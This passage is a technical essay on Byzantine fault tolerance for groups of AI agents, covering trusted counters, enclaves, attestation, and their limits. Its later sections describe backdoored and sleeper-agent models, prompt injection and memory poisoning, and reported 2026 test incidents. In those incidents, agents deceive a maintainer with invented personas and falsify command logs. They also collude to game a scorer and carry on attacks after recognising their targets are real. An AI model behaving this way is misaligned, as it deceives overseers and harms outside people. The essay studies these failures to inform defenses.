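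Madsen and Debois assume that messages arrive within a known time, so silence is evidence of a fault. Without such a limit, Madsen says, the distinction between strong and weak no longer holds, because nobody can tell a withheld message from a late one. Trusted hardware does not supply the limit. Ben-David and Nayak observe that it prevents equivocation but does not guarantee delivery, so the host can still drop or delay anything the seller signs. If B has received the announcement, it can forward the signed copy to C, but if the host has stopped both copies, the buyers can only wait or give up on the seller.

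### Conflicts of meaning

The formal definition compares messages as strings of symbols. This is enough in an ordinary replicated service, where a contradiction is two different requests for the same position in the sequence, and a program can find it by comparing them. But agents often write to each other in natural language, where statements can conflict even if they don't share a position in any sequence.

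Suppose the seller writes "The van is B's for $9,000" under number 7 and "We have decided to go with C's offer" under number 8. Both messages satisfy the definition. If both buyers receive the complete sequence, they have evidence of the contradiction, but noticing it requires understanding the two sentences. Each buyer could ask a language model to look for contradictions, but then their agreement would depend on the models' judgement, and the two models might disagree.

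The same message can also mean different things to different recipients. If the seller sends both buyers "Congratulations, you have won" under one counter value, each buyer will think it has won the van.

Forcing the seller to send everything to everyone would not be a good solution, because negotiators have legitimate reasons to tell different people different things. The seller may ask B for $9,000 and C for $9,500, and neither buyer would want the other to see its bids. Clement and colleagues' definition allows this, since it forbids different messages only where the protocol requires the same one. But if private offers and announcements are numbered from the same gapless counter, C sees a gap and stops processing whenever the seller sends B a private offer.

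Fixed identifiers fit negotiation better, because a buyer can check each announcement by itself and gaps do not matter. The protocol could require every binding announcement to be a short form containing the lot, the buyer's name and the price, with one identifier per lot. The seller would also sign its other messages, but these would be private and non-binding. A buyer that pays only after receiving a valid form cannot lose its money to a second sale of the same van.

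The protection then covers only the statements for which the designer has provided a form. The seller can still privately tell each buyer that it is the highest bidder, and so push both to raise their offers. Those messages contradict each other, but no counter will prevent them, because the protocol never required them to be the same.

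## Can an agent that runs exactly as attested still be Byzantine?

A trusted counter still allows an agent to lie, as long as it tells everyone the same lie. Running the whole agent in an enclave is meant to give a stronger guarantee. If the weights, the inference code and the surrounding program all run inside the enclave, the host cannot alter how the agent produces its messages, and the other members can confirm this through attestation. The host can only stop the agent or interfere with message delivery. On this view, the agent fails the way a trusted component does, and a group needs 2f+1 members instead of 3f+1.

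Researchers have proved versions of this argument for ordinary programs, and engineers have built working systems on it. Whether it applies to AI agents depends on the definition of a fault used in the proofs.

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, review changes to a company's payment software. Each reads a proposed change and reports "safe" or "unsafe" to the others, and the change goes live if two of them report "safe".

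### Replaying the sender's program

Clement and colleagues proved that a designer can convert a protocol that tolerates f crashed members into one that tolerates f Byzantine members, without adding members or messages. The conversion needs non-equivocation and signatures that third parties can verify. Each sender attaches evidence that the correct program would have sent the same message, and each receiver checks the evidence by running that program.

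Suppose A wants to send a message m. Let R be the signed record of everything A has received so far, let S be the signed record of everything it has sent, and let k be the next number from its trusted counter. A signs and sends the bundle (k, m, R, S). B then does the following:

1. It checks A's signature on the bundle and the signatures on all the messages in R and S.
2. It checks that k matches the length of both records, so that A cannot have left anything out.
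3. It starts a fresh copy of A's program, feeds it the messages in R, and confirms that the copy produces the messages in S.
4. It applies the same checks to every message in R, in case A acted on an invalid message from someone else.

If any check fails, B discards the message. The original protocol runs on top of these checks, so a member that lies about its computation has the same effect on the protocol as one that has gone silent, which a crash-tolerant protocol can handle. The counter ensures that B and C replay the same history. Without it, A could keep two valid histories and show one to B and the other to C.

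The method is inefficient even for ordinary programs, because every message carries the sender's full history and every receiver repeats almost all the work of the system. Clement and colleagues call it "clearly not a practical strategy" and suggest that members could reuse earlier checks and periodically agree on checkpoints.

Replay is even harder if A runs a language model. B and C would each need A's weights, which rules out most closed models, and they would have to rerun the model for every message A sends. The outputs would also vary between runs because the model's word choice is partly random. An honest A might report "unsafe" while B's copy, given the same text, reports "safe", and B would then discard A's message.

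A could record the random numbers it used and include them in R. But A's host could try many sets of random numbers and keep one that leads to the verdict it wants, so the group would have to supply the numbers. B would also have to reproduce A's arithmetic exactly, because processors can differ in how they round and a small difference can change a word of the output.

### Moving the whole program into an enclave

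In 2019, Madsen, Gaub and colleagues, in *Transforming byzantine faults using a trusted execution environment*, replaced the replay with trust in hardware. They move the entire protocol into each member's enclave, not just a counter:

1. Each member's program goes into its enclave. A small relay stays outside to pass messages to and from the network.
2. An attestation service checks each enclave and gives the same secret key to all that pass.
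3. Before a message leaves the enclave, the program uses the key to compute an authentication code, a short tag that nobody without the key can produce, and attaches it.
4. The receiving enclave checks the code. If the code is wrong, the program carries on as if no message had arrived.

The proof assumes that an enclave loses its secrets as soon as anyone alters the program or data inside it. A host that replaces the program can still send any message, but without the key, so the other members ignore its messages and the altered member looks crashed. The relay can drop, delay or reorder messages, so the original protocol has to tolerate lost messages as well as crashes.

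Madsen and colleagues illustrate this with a server that controls access to a shared resource. It hands out a single token, and only the client holding the token may use the resource. Suppose an attacker replaces the server's program with one that gives a token to every client that asks. Without the enclaves, two clients could then use the resource at once. The enclaves prevent this because the new program's tokens have no valid code, so the clients keep waiting, as they would if the server had crashed.

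This suits an AI agent much better than replay does. Nobody repeats the computation, so A's peers do not need its weights, and its outputs can vary. After setup, the members exchange no more messages than before. The group needs as many members as the original crash-tolerant protocol, which is 2f+1 for agreeing on the order of requests in a replicated service.

This design's shared key lets a faulty member resend old messages, the flaw that Madsen later reported. The thesis gives the example of a protocol where every member broadcasts a number and then, in a second round, forwards the lowest number it has received. Suppose A, B and C broadcast 5, 3 and 8, so all of them should forward 3. If A's host stops the enclave after the first round, the host can resend C's 8 as A's second-round message, and the message's authentication code will still be valid. A has then sent a wrong message, which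 a protocol designed for crashes and lost messages may not tolerate.

Naming the sender in every message would fix this example, but Madsen warns that it is not enough where malicious members control the network. Those systems need a more general remedy, such as separate signing keys.

The thesis also describes Plundervolt, an attack that made Intel processors miscalculate inside an enclave by lowering their voltage at the right moment. The enclave was running the approved program, and the hardware did not detect the error. Plundervolt no longer works on patched machines, but Madsen concludes from the number of such attacks that the technology does not yet seem mature enough to secure critical systems.

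### Existing protocols in enclaves

Several systems have relied on the idea that a crash-tolerant protocol becomes Byzantine-tolerant once it runs in enclaves. *Engraft* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea on Raft, a widely used protocol in which an elected leader copies each decision into the other members' logs. The paper listed 17 ways a malicious host could tamper with Raft's saved files or network messages. It then used a model checker, which searches a system's possible states for rule violations, to see whether any of the 17 would break Raft's four safety rules.

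Eight of the 17 did. In one case, a group has five members and a majority is three:

1. The leader, N1, copies a decision to N2 and N3. Three members now have it, so it counts as final.
2. N1's host crashes the enclave and restarts it with an older copy of the log, so N1 no longer has the decision.
3. N5, which never received the decision, stands for election. N2 and N3 would refuse to vote for it because their logs are newer, but N1 and N4 vote for it, and with its own vote it has a majority.
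4. As leader, N5 writes a different decision in the same place and copies it to the others.

Every enclave ran the genuine Raft program throughout. The search found no violation within twenty billion states for the remaining nine kinds of tampering, though Wang and colleagues point out that such a search cannot prove Raft correct.

Hosts could also stop the group from making progress. Two malicious hosts in a group of five could drop selected messages so that the leadership passed back and forth between their own members forever.

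Wang and colleagues fixed these problems in a system called Engraft. It encrypts the saved log, and its enclaves communicate only over attested, encrypted channels. Each member also stores its latest vote and a hash of its log in the memory of the other members' enclaves. After a crash, the member collects copies from at least f+1 members and uses the newest, so its host cannot restore an older state unnoticed. If a client gets no answer from the leader, it alerts every member, and they elect a new leader unless the current one responds. A malicious host running the leader must therefore let its enclave process the request or lose the leadership.

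In a test with five members spread over three data centres, Engraft handled about 17,000 requests a second, compared with 76,000 for the same Raft software without the protections. This is a large loss for a database, but still far more decisions a second than a group of language models would make. Engraft needs 2f+1 machines to survive f Byzantine hosts, on the stated condition that the machines have "well-behaved enclaves".

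In *RECIPE*, Giantsidi, Giortamis and colleagues (2025) turned the approach into a software library that protects existing protocols without changing their core logic. They applied it to Raft and three other crash-tolerant protocols, each with 2f+1 members. They measured up to 24 times the throughput of PBFT and up to 5.9 times that of Damysus, a recent protocol built on small trusted components. Some of the gain presumably comes from the fast networking hardware that Recipe also uses. A service gives keys only to machines that pass attestation, and a machine that restarts has to pass again and join as a new member.

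Giantsidi and colleagues reason that an attested machine will follow the protocol and so cannot send conflicting statements. This is a fair inference for Raft once the design prevents copying and rewinding, because Raft's rules determine what a member sends to whom. It does not hold for a language model with a messaging tool, which can run exactly as attested and still tell each of two buyers that they have won the van.

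### What the proofs count as a fault

Clement and colleagues define a Byzantine member as one that may deviate arbitrarily from the correct behaviour of the protocol it implements. Madsen and colleagues model a Byzantine fault as the removal, addition or replacement of the programs that make up a member. Under both definitions, a fault is a departure from the approved program, so a member that runs that program unaltered is correct, whatever the program does.

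Suppose the token server's developers mistakenly released a version that gives a token to every client that asks. Its measurement is now the approved one, so the attestation service gives it the key. Its tokens have valid codes, and two clients use the resource at once. The enclaves detect no fault because the definition does not count this behavior as one.

Madsen acknowledges in the thesis that the translation cannot protect against mistakes in implementing the protocol, and assumes that there are none. This is reasonable for most protocols, since nobody expects an algorithm's guarantees to hold for a program that implements it wrongly. But Madsen also mentions a use of agreement protocols for which the assumption fails. The operator of a critical system may run several different implementations and have them vote on each output, so that a mistake in one does no harm. The review group works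 in the same way, because the company employs three reviewers so that it doesn't have to rely on the judgement of one.

The group could therefore hold its members to either of two specifications, "run this program faithfully" or "serve the group's task honestly". An agent can satisfy one and violate the other:

| Case | Runs the program faithfully? | Serves the task honestly? | Passes attestation? |
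|---|---|---|---|
| A sound model reviews an ordinary change correctly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The host replaces the model with another | No | Unknown | No |
| A misaligned model finds a flaw and reports "safe" | Yes | No | Yes |
| A sound model obeys an instruction hidden in the change | Yes | No | Yes |

In the misaligned case, the developer's training produced a model that hides flaws. The host has done nothing wrong, and the enclave protects the model from interference as well as it would protect a sound one.

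In the hidden-instruction case, the model may have no harmful aim. Someone has put a comment in the code telling any AI reviewer to report "safe", and the model complies. The replay method would not catch this, because Clement and colleagues assume that inputs from outside the group, such as clients' requests, are valid. B would give the same comment to its copy of A's model, and the copy would probably comply too. The enclave method would not catch it either, because the authentication codes cover messages between members and the comment comes from outside. Even if the programmer had signed the comment, the signature would show only who wrote it.

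Faithful execution is sometimes all that a group needs. A company might run one assistant on three machines so that the service survives a hardware failure. It has chosen the model and accepts responsibility for what the model does, so the copies only have to stay identical. In that case, 2f+1 attested members are enough, provided the design also handles replayed, copied and rewound enclaves. The group will then reliably reproduce the model's decisions, including the bad ones. But when the members are supposed to check one another's judgement, as A, B and C are, testing only for faithful execution leaves that judgement untested.

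### Cheating within the rules

Madsen warns that the enclave translation does not protect against a malicious actor that can obey every rule of the process "but still cheat in some way". The thesis gives the example of a member that withholds messages, but a later section on lying is closer to the case of a misaligned agent.

In that discussion, a supplier has to install new security software before a customer will share confidential documents with it. A security company certifies the installation, and all three record their steps in a shared system that runs in enclaves. The system prevents the supplier from claiming a certificate that the security company never issued, but it doesn't prevent the security company from certifying software that was never installed. The system would then correctly record that the company issued the certificate, even though the certificate is false. Madsen calls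 this gap between the record and the facts the digital-real-world disconnect.

A misaligned agent can itself be the source of a lie. When A finds a flaw and reports "safe", the attested program produces the lie inside the enclave as an output, whereas the supplier's lie came from a person outside and entered as an input. The protections treat both lies the same way because they guarantee only that a message is authentic.

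An actor can even do harm without stating anything false. Madsen cites work by Heindel and Weber on a participant who follows every rule of a process but chooses permitted steps that force the others into worse choices. A misaligned reviewer could similarly approve every change from one supplier promptly but keep asking reasonable questions about a rival's changes.

The remedies in the thesis all work outside the enclave. Members can check a claim themselves when that is easy, as when a seller confirms that a payment has arrived before shipping the goods. When it is hard, they can ask a third party they trust. They can also design the process so that every step is only an exchange of information, since a company accepts by sending an acceptance through the system. But Madsen admits that this last approach can guarantee only what actors say they do, not that they do it.

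Easy checking would help the review group in some cases. If A reports "unsafe" and includes an input that makes the software pay the wrong person, B and C can run the software on that input and confirm the flaw. A false "safe" report is much harder to expose, because no single test shows that a program has no flaws.

### Why a counter is different

The objection that a genuine program may be a bad one applies to every trusted component, including a counter. If a counter's code contained an error, every counter with the approved measurement would share it. Designers accept this risk because the counter's main requirement is simple. It must never sign two different messages with the same number, and a reader can check whether a short program satisfies that.

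Raft is already much harder to check. It has an exact specification and a short list of safety rules, yet the search by Wang and colleagues could cover only part of its possible behaviour. They mention an earlier proof of Raft's safety, verified end to end by computer, but it took 45,000 additional lines of code and did not consider malicious hosts. They also caution that putting more software into an enclave raises the chance of a vulnerability that undermines the enclave's protection.

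A language model has no specification that determines its correct output. Developers publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave, but these are written in ordinary language and leave much to judgement. No one can derive the correct review of a particular software change from them, the way one can derive the correct reply to a vote request from Raft's rules. Nor can anyone read the weights to check that they match the description, so trust in a model has to rest on other evidence, such as tests. The inference code does have a specification, which is to compute the next word from the weights and the text so far, and a faulty implementation would violate it. But an implementation that meets this specification will run a misaligned model as accurately as an aligned one.

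### Honest logic as a separate assumption

Some protocol designers state their assumption about the program's behaviour separately from their assumption about the hardware. In *Not eXactly Byzantine*, Leinweber and Hartenstein (2025) present NxBFT, a protocol for federations such as transport companies that run a joint ticketing system. They assume that the operators do not attack their own trusted hardware and, separately, that the operators do not manipulate the application's business logic, which decides what a ticket costs or whether a passenger has checked out.

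NxBFT needs the second assumption because its enclaves are small. They contain a shared source of random choices and a signing service that prevents equivocation. The application runs outside them on the operator's machine. The enclaves ensure that all the companies process the same requests in the same order, but a company could still give its passengers wrong answers. PBFT guards against this by having the client wait for f+1 matching replies, at least one of which must come from a correct member. In NxBFT, the client accepts a single reply, which lets the companies divide the requests among themselves and process more of them.

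Leinweber and Hartenstein argue that the application can be trusted because its operators are highly regulated and a passenger can directly observe a wrong charge and have it corrected. Neither condition obviously holds for the review group. A false "safe" verdict may go unnoticed until someone exploits the flaw, and by then the money may be gone.

Putting the application inside the enclave would remove part of the assumption, since attestation could then show that an operator has not altered the application. It would not show whether the unaltered application gives the right answers. The ticketing companies can settle that among themselves by testing the program against the fare rules, but they have no such rules for testing a language model.

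### Equivocation, evasion and false inputs

The two translations cover every active fault, meaning one where a member sends something wrong rather than nothing, as long as correct behavior is defined by the program. Active faults fall into two classes, equivocation and evasion. A member commits evasion when it sends a message that the inputs it has received could not have produced. For example, if the review program requires a member to read a change before reporting on it, a member that reports "safe" without having received the change commits evasion.

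A trusted counter prevents equivocation but not evasion, because it will sign any message once. Replay catches evasion by recomputing the message from the inputs, and an enclave prevents evasion by letting only the approved program compute messages.

Suppose A reads the change, finds code that diverts payments, and reports "safe" to both B and C. A has not equivocated, because B and C receive the same report. Nor is this evasion, because A did receive the change, and "safe" is one of the two reports the program allows after reading one. B and C would receive the same report if A had looked carefully and found nothing.

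Changing what counts as A's program does not help. If the program includes the model, a perfect replay would confirm that the model produced the false report from its inputs. If the program is only the code that collects and sends votes, the model's verdict is an outside input, and Clement and colleagues assume outside inputs are valid.

Random sampling weakens the test further. Replay can expose a wrong output from an ordinary deterministic program because only one output fits a given history. A language model usually gives both "safe" and "unsafe" some probability, so either report could have come from the same text. An enclave can still show that the model produced the report it sent. This helps against a host that wants to forge A's vote, but not against a misaligned model that produces a false report itself.

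Ordinary Byzantine protocols cannot detect such a lie either, because a member can claim any starting value and then follow every rule. These protocols assume that at most f members will lie and include enough others to outweigh them. This protects the review group only if its designers count A among the f members that might lie, which they will not do if they treat attestation as proof that A can only crash.

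## Do unmodified models act against others in practice?

An agent can run the approved program and still lie to the group or harm it. The evidence that this happens in practice comes from research on behaviours hidden in weights, incidents during tests in 2026, and attacks that redirect a sound model through the text it reads. If it never happened, a group could safely treat its attested agents as members that can only crash. None of the published accounts describes agents under remote attestation, so the statements below about what attestation would have caught are inferences from what a measurement covers.

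### Backdoors that testing cannot find

A developer can hide a backdoor in at least some kinds of model so well that no practical test finds it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. In its example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by making tiny changes, such as altering the last digits of the loan amount, and it can sell this service to applicants.

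In the formal version, an honest training procedure returns a classifier h, which answers 1 or −1. The dishonest procedure returns a classifier h̃ and a key. Anyone with the key can turn an input x into a very similar input x′ for which

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from h without the key. Goldwasser and colleagues define two strengths of this guarantee:

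- **Black-box undetectability.** The bank can submit inputs and see the answers, but it cannot find even one input on which h̃ and h differ.
- **White-box undetectability.** The bank also has the weights, and still cannot tell which procedure produced the model.

The black-box construction works for any classifier. The company adds a part that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature and changes the answer if it does. The bank would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor without the key, so the proof needs only a secure signature scheme. Someone who reads the weights might still notice the added part.

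The white-box construction rules that out too, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove it only for two simple kinds of model, one based on random Fourier features and the other a neural network with a single hidden layer. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm starts from. Even someone given those numbers could detect the tampering only by solving problems that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

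An enclave could therefore attest that the company trained the model with the agreed algorithm and data, but the backdoor would still be there. Goldwasser and colleagues say the client would also have to supply the random numbers or get proof that nobody had chosen them.

The 2022 white-box proof does not cover large language models. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that one common way of planting a backdoor in such models cannot hide it from a defender in this way. The attacker adds poisoned examples to the training data, and only their labels carry information about the trigger. If training on m labelled examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with m such examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. So a trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install. In experiments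 on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the trigger was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, which an auditor who has never seen the backdoor activate does not have. The proof also does not cover backdoors planted through the random numbers or by editing the weights directly. Developers control both, so the result is more reassuring about outsiders who slip examples into the training data than about a dishonest developer.

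### Sleeper agents

A trigger can also be quite ordinary. In the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave helpfully during evaluation and harmfully when the context changed, for instance when the system prompt gave a different year. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), which recounts the experiment, points out that such models pass standard safety evaluations. The experiment shows that a model can hide harmful behaviour, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such behaviour, because Hubinger and colleagues trained it in deliberately.

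*SilentCall* (2026) applies the idea to agents that use tools. The researchers trained an open-weight agent on pairs of conversations that were identical except that one copy had a system date in 2026 and an extra tool call that sent credentials to an outsider. The trained agent gives the user the same answer whatever the date, but in 2026 it also makes the extra call. Checking only its answers would miss this, and filtering its inputs doesn't help unless the operator knows that the date is the trigger.

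Detection has improved since 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had backdoors producing a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. It did less well when the hidden behaviour was writing insecure code, where the output varies from case to case, and reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models. The tests covered models with up to 14 billion parameters, and the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context.

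The same analysis also reports that simple classifiers reading a model's internal activations could tell when a sleeper agent was about to turn harmful, scoring above 99% where guessing would score 50%. Some did so without any information about the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that lists suspicious phrases for an auditor to investigate. When applied to a public copy of a sleeper agent whose trigger was a deployment marker, it ranked phrases about deployment highest, but none of the phrases set off the behaviour.

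All of these tests used backdoors that researchers had planted for study, so they provide little evidence of how well these methods would work against a backdoor that a capable developer designed to escape them.

Unless someone had added the backdoor after the group fixed the expected hash, attestation would probably not have flagged the *SilentCall* agent, because its weights and code are the same before and after the date changes. Once somebody found the backdoor, every group could use attestation to refuse agents with that hash.

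If agent A in the payment review has a backdoor, it can cause harm without equivocating, by reporting "safe" to both B and C whenever a change contains the trigger.

### Incidents during tests in 2026

Between April and July 2026, agents acted against real people and organisations during tests of their hacking skills. Three organisations published accounts of these incidents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an *Incident Report* about its own tests. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, sent investigators to OpenAI and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed its past tests in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

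| | AISI | METR | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the tests | 122 runs of seven models | Tens of thousands of agents | 141,006 runs |
| How many acted against outsiders | 10 runs | About 700 agents | 6 runs |
| Models that did so | Claude Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | An internal OpenAI research model, GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5, an internal research model |
| Internet access | Open on purpose | Agents meant to be isolated | Open by mistake |
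| Safeguards | Cyber classifiers off | Cyber classifiers off for GPT-5.6 Sol | Classifiers and monitoring off |

The classifiers in the last row are separate filters that block dangerous uses of a model, so switching them off does not change the weights. METR understood that neither OpenAI model was a "helpful-only" version, meaning one without the usual safety training, and Anthropic says the same of its three models.

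In AISI's tests, agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. One Mythos 5 agent instead tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

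AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two in a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. These nine runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but some agents broke the rules even with correct instructions. AISI does not yet know to what extent the agents believed the situation was fictional.

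OpenAI's agents were working separately on a set of hacking tasks, many of which were impossible by mistake. METR found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to exchange messages on a shared board, and that about 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Their main aim was apparently to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack lay outside their task. One continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Another refused to take part, and a third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, but METR found no agent that alerted a human.

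METR's account also has limits. OpenAI set the period that METR investigated, and the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the transcripts because there were too many for people to read. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR says it cannot rule out that the model misled its investigators.

In Anthropic's tests, the prompt falsely stated that the models had no internet access. Opus 4.7 entered a real company's systems in four runs, and each time it recognised that they were real and carried on. Mythos 5 noted that publishing a malicious software package would be unacceptable on the real internet, but reasoned that it must be in a simulation. The package ran on 15 real systems. The internal research model stopped its attack on its own when it concluded that its target was real.

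Anthropic regards these incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. That seems fair for a model that has been told its targets are simulated, but less so for the four runs in which Opus 4.7 carried on. The distinction matters for deciding what to fix, but a member that does harm because of a false belief is still faulty and counts towards f.

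### How often, and under what conditions

The rates differ widely across the three accounts. The six runs Anthropic found were about one in 23,500, while in AISI's tests the rate was one in twelve. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were at most a few per cent of those OpenAI had launched, but more than half of those that used the board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in.

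Opportunity and company probably explain part of the difference. Most of OpenAI's agents never found the board, so they had no attack to join. Members of a voting group exchange messages by design, which makes them more like the agents on the board than like those working alone. On the other hand, every agent in these incidents had instructions to break into something, and many faced a task they could not complete. An agent that reviews payment software has no such instructions. The figures show that genuine models can act against outsiders, and that hundreds can do so together, but they do not give the probability that a reviewer will lie to its peers. (The next section takes up what shared causes of failure do to the number of agents a group needs.)

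The agents mostly treated one another as allies. METR describes agents that gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. Such cooperation is a concern in a group whose members are supposed to check each other, because Byzantine protocols assume that no more than f members will collude.

### What attestation would have caught

Checking the weights would not have flagged any of these incidents, since the models were the ones the testers had chosen to run, but checking the code might have flagged two of them.

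First, if a group's expected measurement had included the safeguard classifiers, an agent running without them would have failed the check. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour it found, and METR thinks OpenAI's classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack. However, these classifiers are designed to detect hacking, so they would not flag a false "safe" report about a software change.

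The second concerns tampering by the agents. Some of OpenAI's agents altered the software that carried out their commands, so that the record showed one command while another ran. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all of them small experiments. A measurement taken at launch would have missed this, but a later one that covered the altered software could have detected it. When an agent can change its surroundings, there is reason to measure them more than once and to keep them out of its reach.

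None of the harm depended on equivocation. OpenAI's agents coordinated on a common board, where all of them could read the same messages. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents published keys and began to sign their messages. Honest groups use signatures and a single shared record to reach agreement, and colluding groups can use them equally well.

In AISI's test, one agent used a different kind of deception by inventing people and speaking as them. A trusted counter would not have prevented this, because each invented person could have made the same statement to everyone. A group can prevent it by accepting only one listed key per member.

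### Hijacking through inputs

A sound model can also do harm when someone else's text redirects it, which is called prompt injection. In AISI's tests, an agent tried to do this by planting hidden instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might read and follow them. Success rates depend heavily on the attack and the system. The system that Nguyen and Husain simulated stopped only about half of prompt injection attacks.

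Attacks on memory can succeed more often. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reports that a 2025 attack called MINJA planted false records in an agent's memory with a success rate of 98.2%. The attacker only had to send the agent queries and needed no access to the memory. The figure counts successful injections, not the harmful actions that followed. Chu also describes how a document retrieved during a routine search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and affect an unrelated task weeks later.

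These rates are hard to apply to current agents because they come from particular set-ups, and some of Nguyen and Husain's agents ran on much older models than those in the July incidents. Chu found no benchmark for attacks that persist across sessions, so the available figures on these attacks come mainly from researchers who set out to show that an attack works.

As with EchoLeak, attesting the weights and code would not have detected anything wrong here. Measuring the memory as well would show that it had changed, but an agent's memory changes whenever the agent works, and a hash cannot distinguish a false record from a true one. Chu argues more generally that a control at one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack at another. Chu's survey divides an agent into seven layers, including the model, its memory and its coordination with other agents, and defines them so that their trust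 boundaries do not overlap. The argument therefore holds for a real system only to the extent that the system matches these layers. For a hash of the weights and a false record in memory, the match seems good.

To hijack an agent, an attacker must get it to read text they control, so a group can reduce the risk by restricting what its members read. The review group can do little of this because its job is to read changes written by other people. All three members also read the same change, so a single hidden comment could redirect all of them.

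A hijacked member can also pass the attack on to others. Chu describes a compromised agent that uses its peers' trust to spread malicious instructions through a whole network of agents. In the review group, A could attach such instructions to its report. The report's signature would be valid because A did send it. Non-equivocation would not help, because A could send the same malicious report to both B and C.

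## How many agents are needed once equivocation is ruled out?

When a group's task is to put messages in one order, a trusted counter and signatures together reduce the number of members it needs from 3f+1 to 2f+1. This reduction does not hold for some other tasks, such as agreeing on a price or verdict that the members formed themselves. One member can spoil the result there by giving everyone the same wrong answer, which a counter does not prevent. For these tasks, f has to include every member that might give such an answer, whether because of its host, its weights or something it has read.

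### Why 2f+1 needs both signatures and non-equivocation

Clement and colleagues prove that a group on an asynchronous network, where messages can take any length of time, still needs 3f+1 members if it has only non-equivocation or only transferable authentication (signatures that still convince third parties when forwarded).

The proofs concern reliable broadcast, in which one member sends a message to all the others. A correct sender must eventually accept its own message, and if one correct member accepts a message, every correct member must accept the same one. Reaching a joint decision is at least as hard, so the limit also applies to joint decisions. Each proof splits 3f members into three equal parts and shows that the protocol fails. With f = 1, each part is a single member, called A, B or C, and A is the sender.

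Consider first a group whose members cannot equivocate but have no transferable signatures. B can tell that a message came from A, but it cannot prove this to C. Clement and colleagues compare four runs of the same protocol:

1. A sends "yes", and C has crashed. A and B cannot wait for C, so they accept "yes".
2. A sends "yes" and B accepts it. Then A crashes, and nothing from A ever reaches C. C must also accept "yes", although it has heard only from B.
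3. Nobody is faulty, but A's messages to C are slow. C sees what it saw in run 2, so it accepts "yes".
4. A sends "no", and its messages to C are slow again. B is faulty and sends C exactly what it sent in run 3. C accepts "yes", while A accepts its own "no".

In run 4, B falsely reports what A said. This is not equivocation, because B could make the same false report to everyone. If A had signed its message, B would have needed a signed "yes" from A to back up its report, and none exists.

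If members can sign messages but can still equivocate, A can sign "yes" for B and "no" for C. Suppose messages between B and C are slow. B can't distinguish this from a run in which C has crashed, so B accepts "yes". C can't tell whether B has crashed, so it accepts "no". Both signatures are genuine, and the evidence against A arrives after B and C have decided.

With both capabilities, A can sign only one statement for this broadcast, and B can forward it but cannot invent another. This prevents both failures, and the replay conversion achieves agreement with 2f+1 members.

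### Weak and strong validity

A group that always decides "yes" never disagrees, so a protocol also needs a validity rule defining which outcomes are acceptable. Whether 2f+1 members are enough depends on which validity rule the group needs.

Under weak validity, if no member is faulty and all propose the same value, the group must choose that value. If even one member is faulty, the group may choose a different one. *Byzantine-Tolerant Consensus in GPU-Inspired Shared Memory* (2025) gives the example of a group that settles on 1 under faulty members' influence although every correct member proposed 0.

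Strong validity has two definitions, both of which count only the inputs of correct members. In *On the Validity of Consensus* (Civit and Gilbert, 2023), it means that if all correct members propose the same value, the group must choose that value. The GPU paper calls this the common-value rule and uses "strong" for a stricter rule, under which the group must choose a value that at least one correct member proposed. The two rules are equivalent when there are only two possible values, because if the correct members disagree, each value was proposed by at least one of them.

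The reduction to 2f+1 holds for weak validity. Ben-David and Nayak point out that strong validity still requires n > 3f on an asynchronous network. The same is true on a partially synchronous one, where messages may be late for an unknown period but after that arrive within some time limit.

Weak validity is enough for a replicated service, where the inputs are client requests and either of two genuine requests may come first as long as every copy uses the same order. If clients sign their requests, a faulty member cannot invent one. Aguilera and colleagues cite the 2f+1 result for this task. When agents vote on their own judgements, however, the inputs come from the members themselves, and the goal is to exclude the faulty members' inputs.

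### Why a counter does not help with judgements

Three agents, one of which may be faulty, have to choose between two suppliers, Acme and Birch. A votes for Acme and B for Birch, and nothing has arrived from C. The group cannot wait for C, because C may have crashed. Two situations are possible:

- A is faulty, and C is correct but slow and has voted for Birch. Both correct members want Birch, so the group must choose Birch.
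- B is faulty, and C is correct but slow and has voted for Acme. The group must choose Acme.

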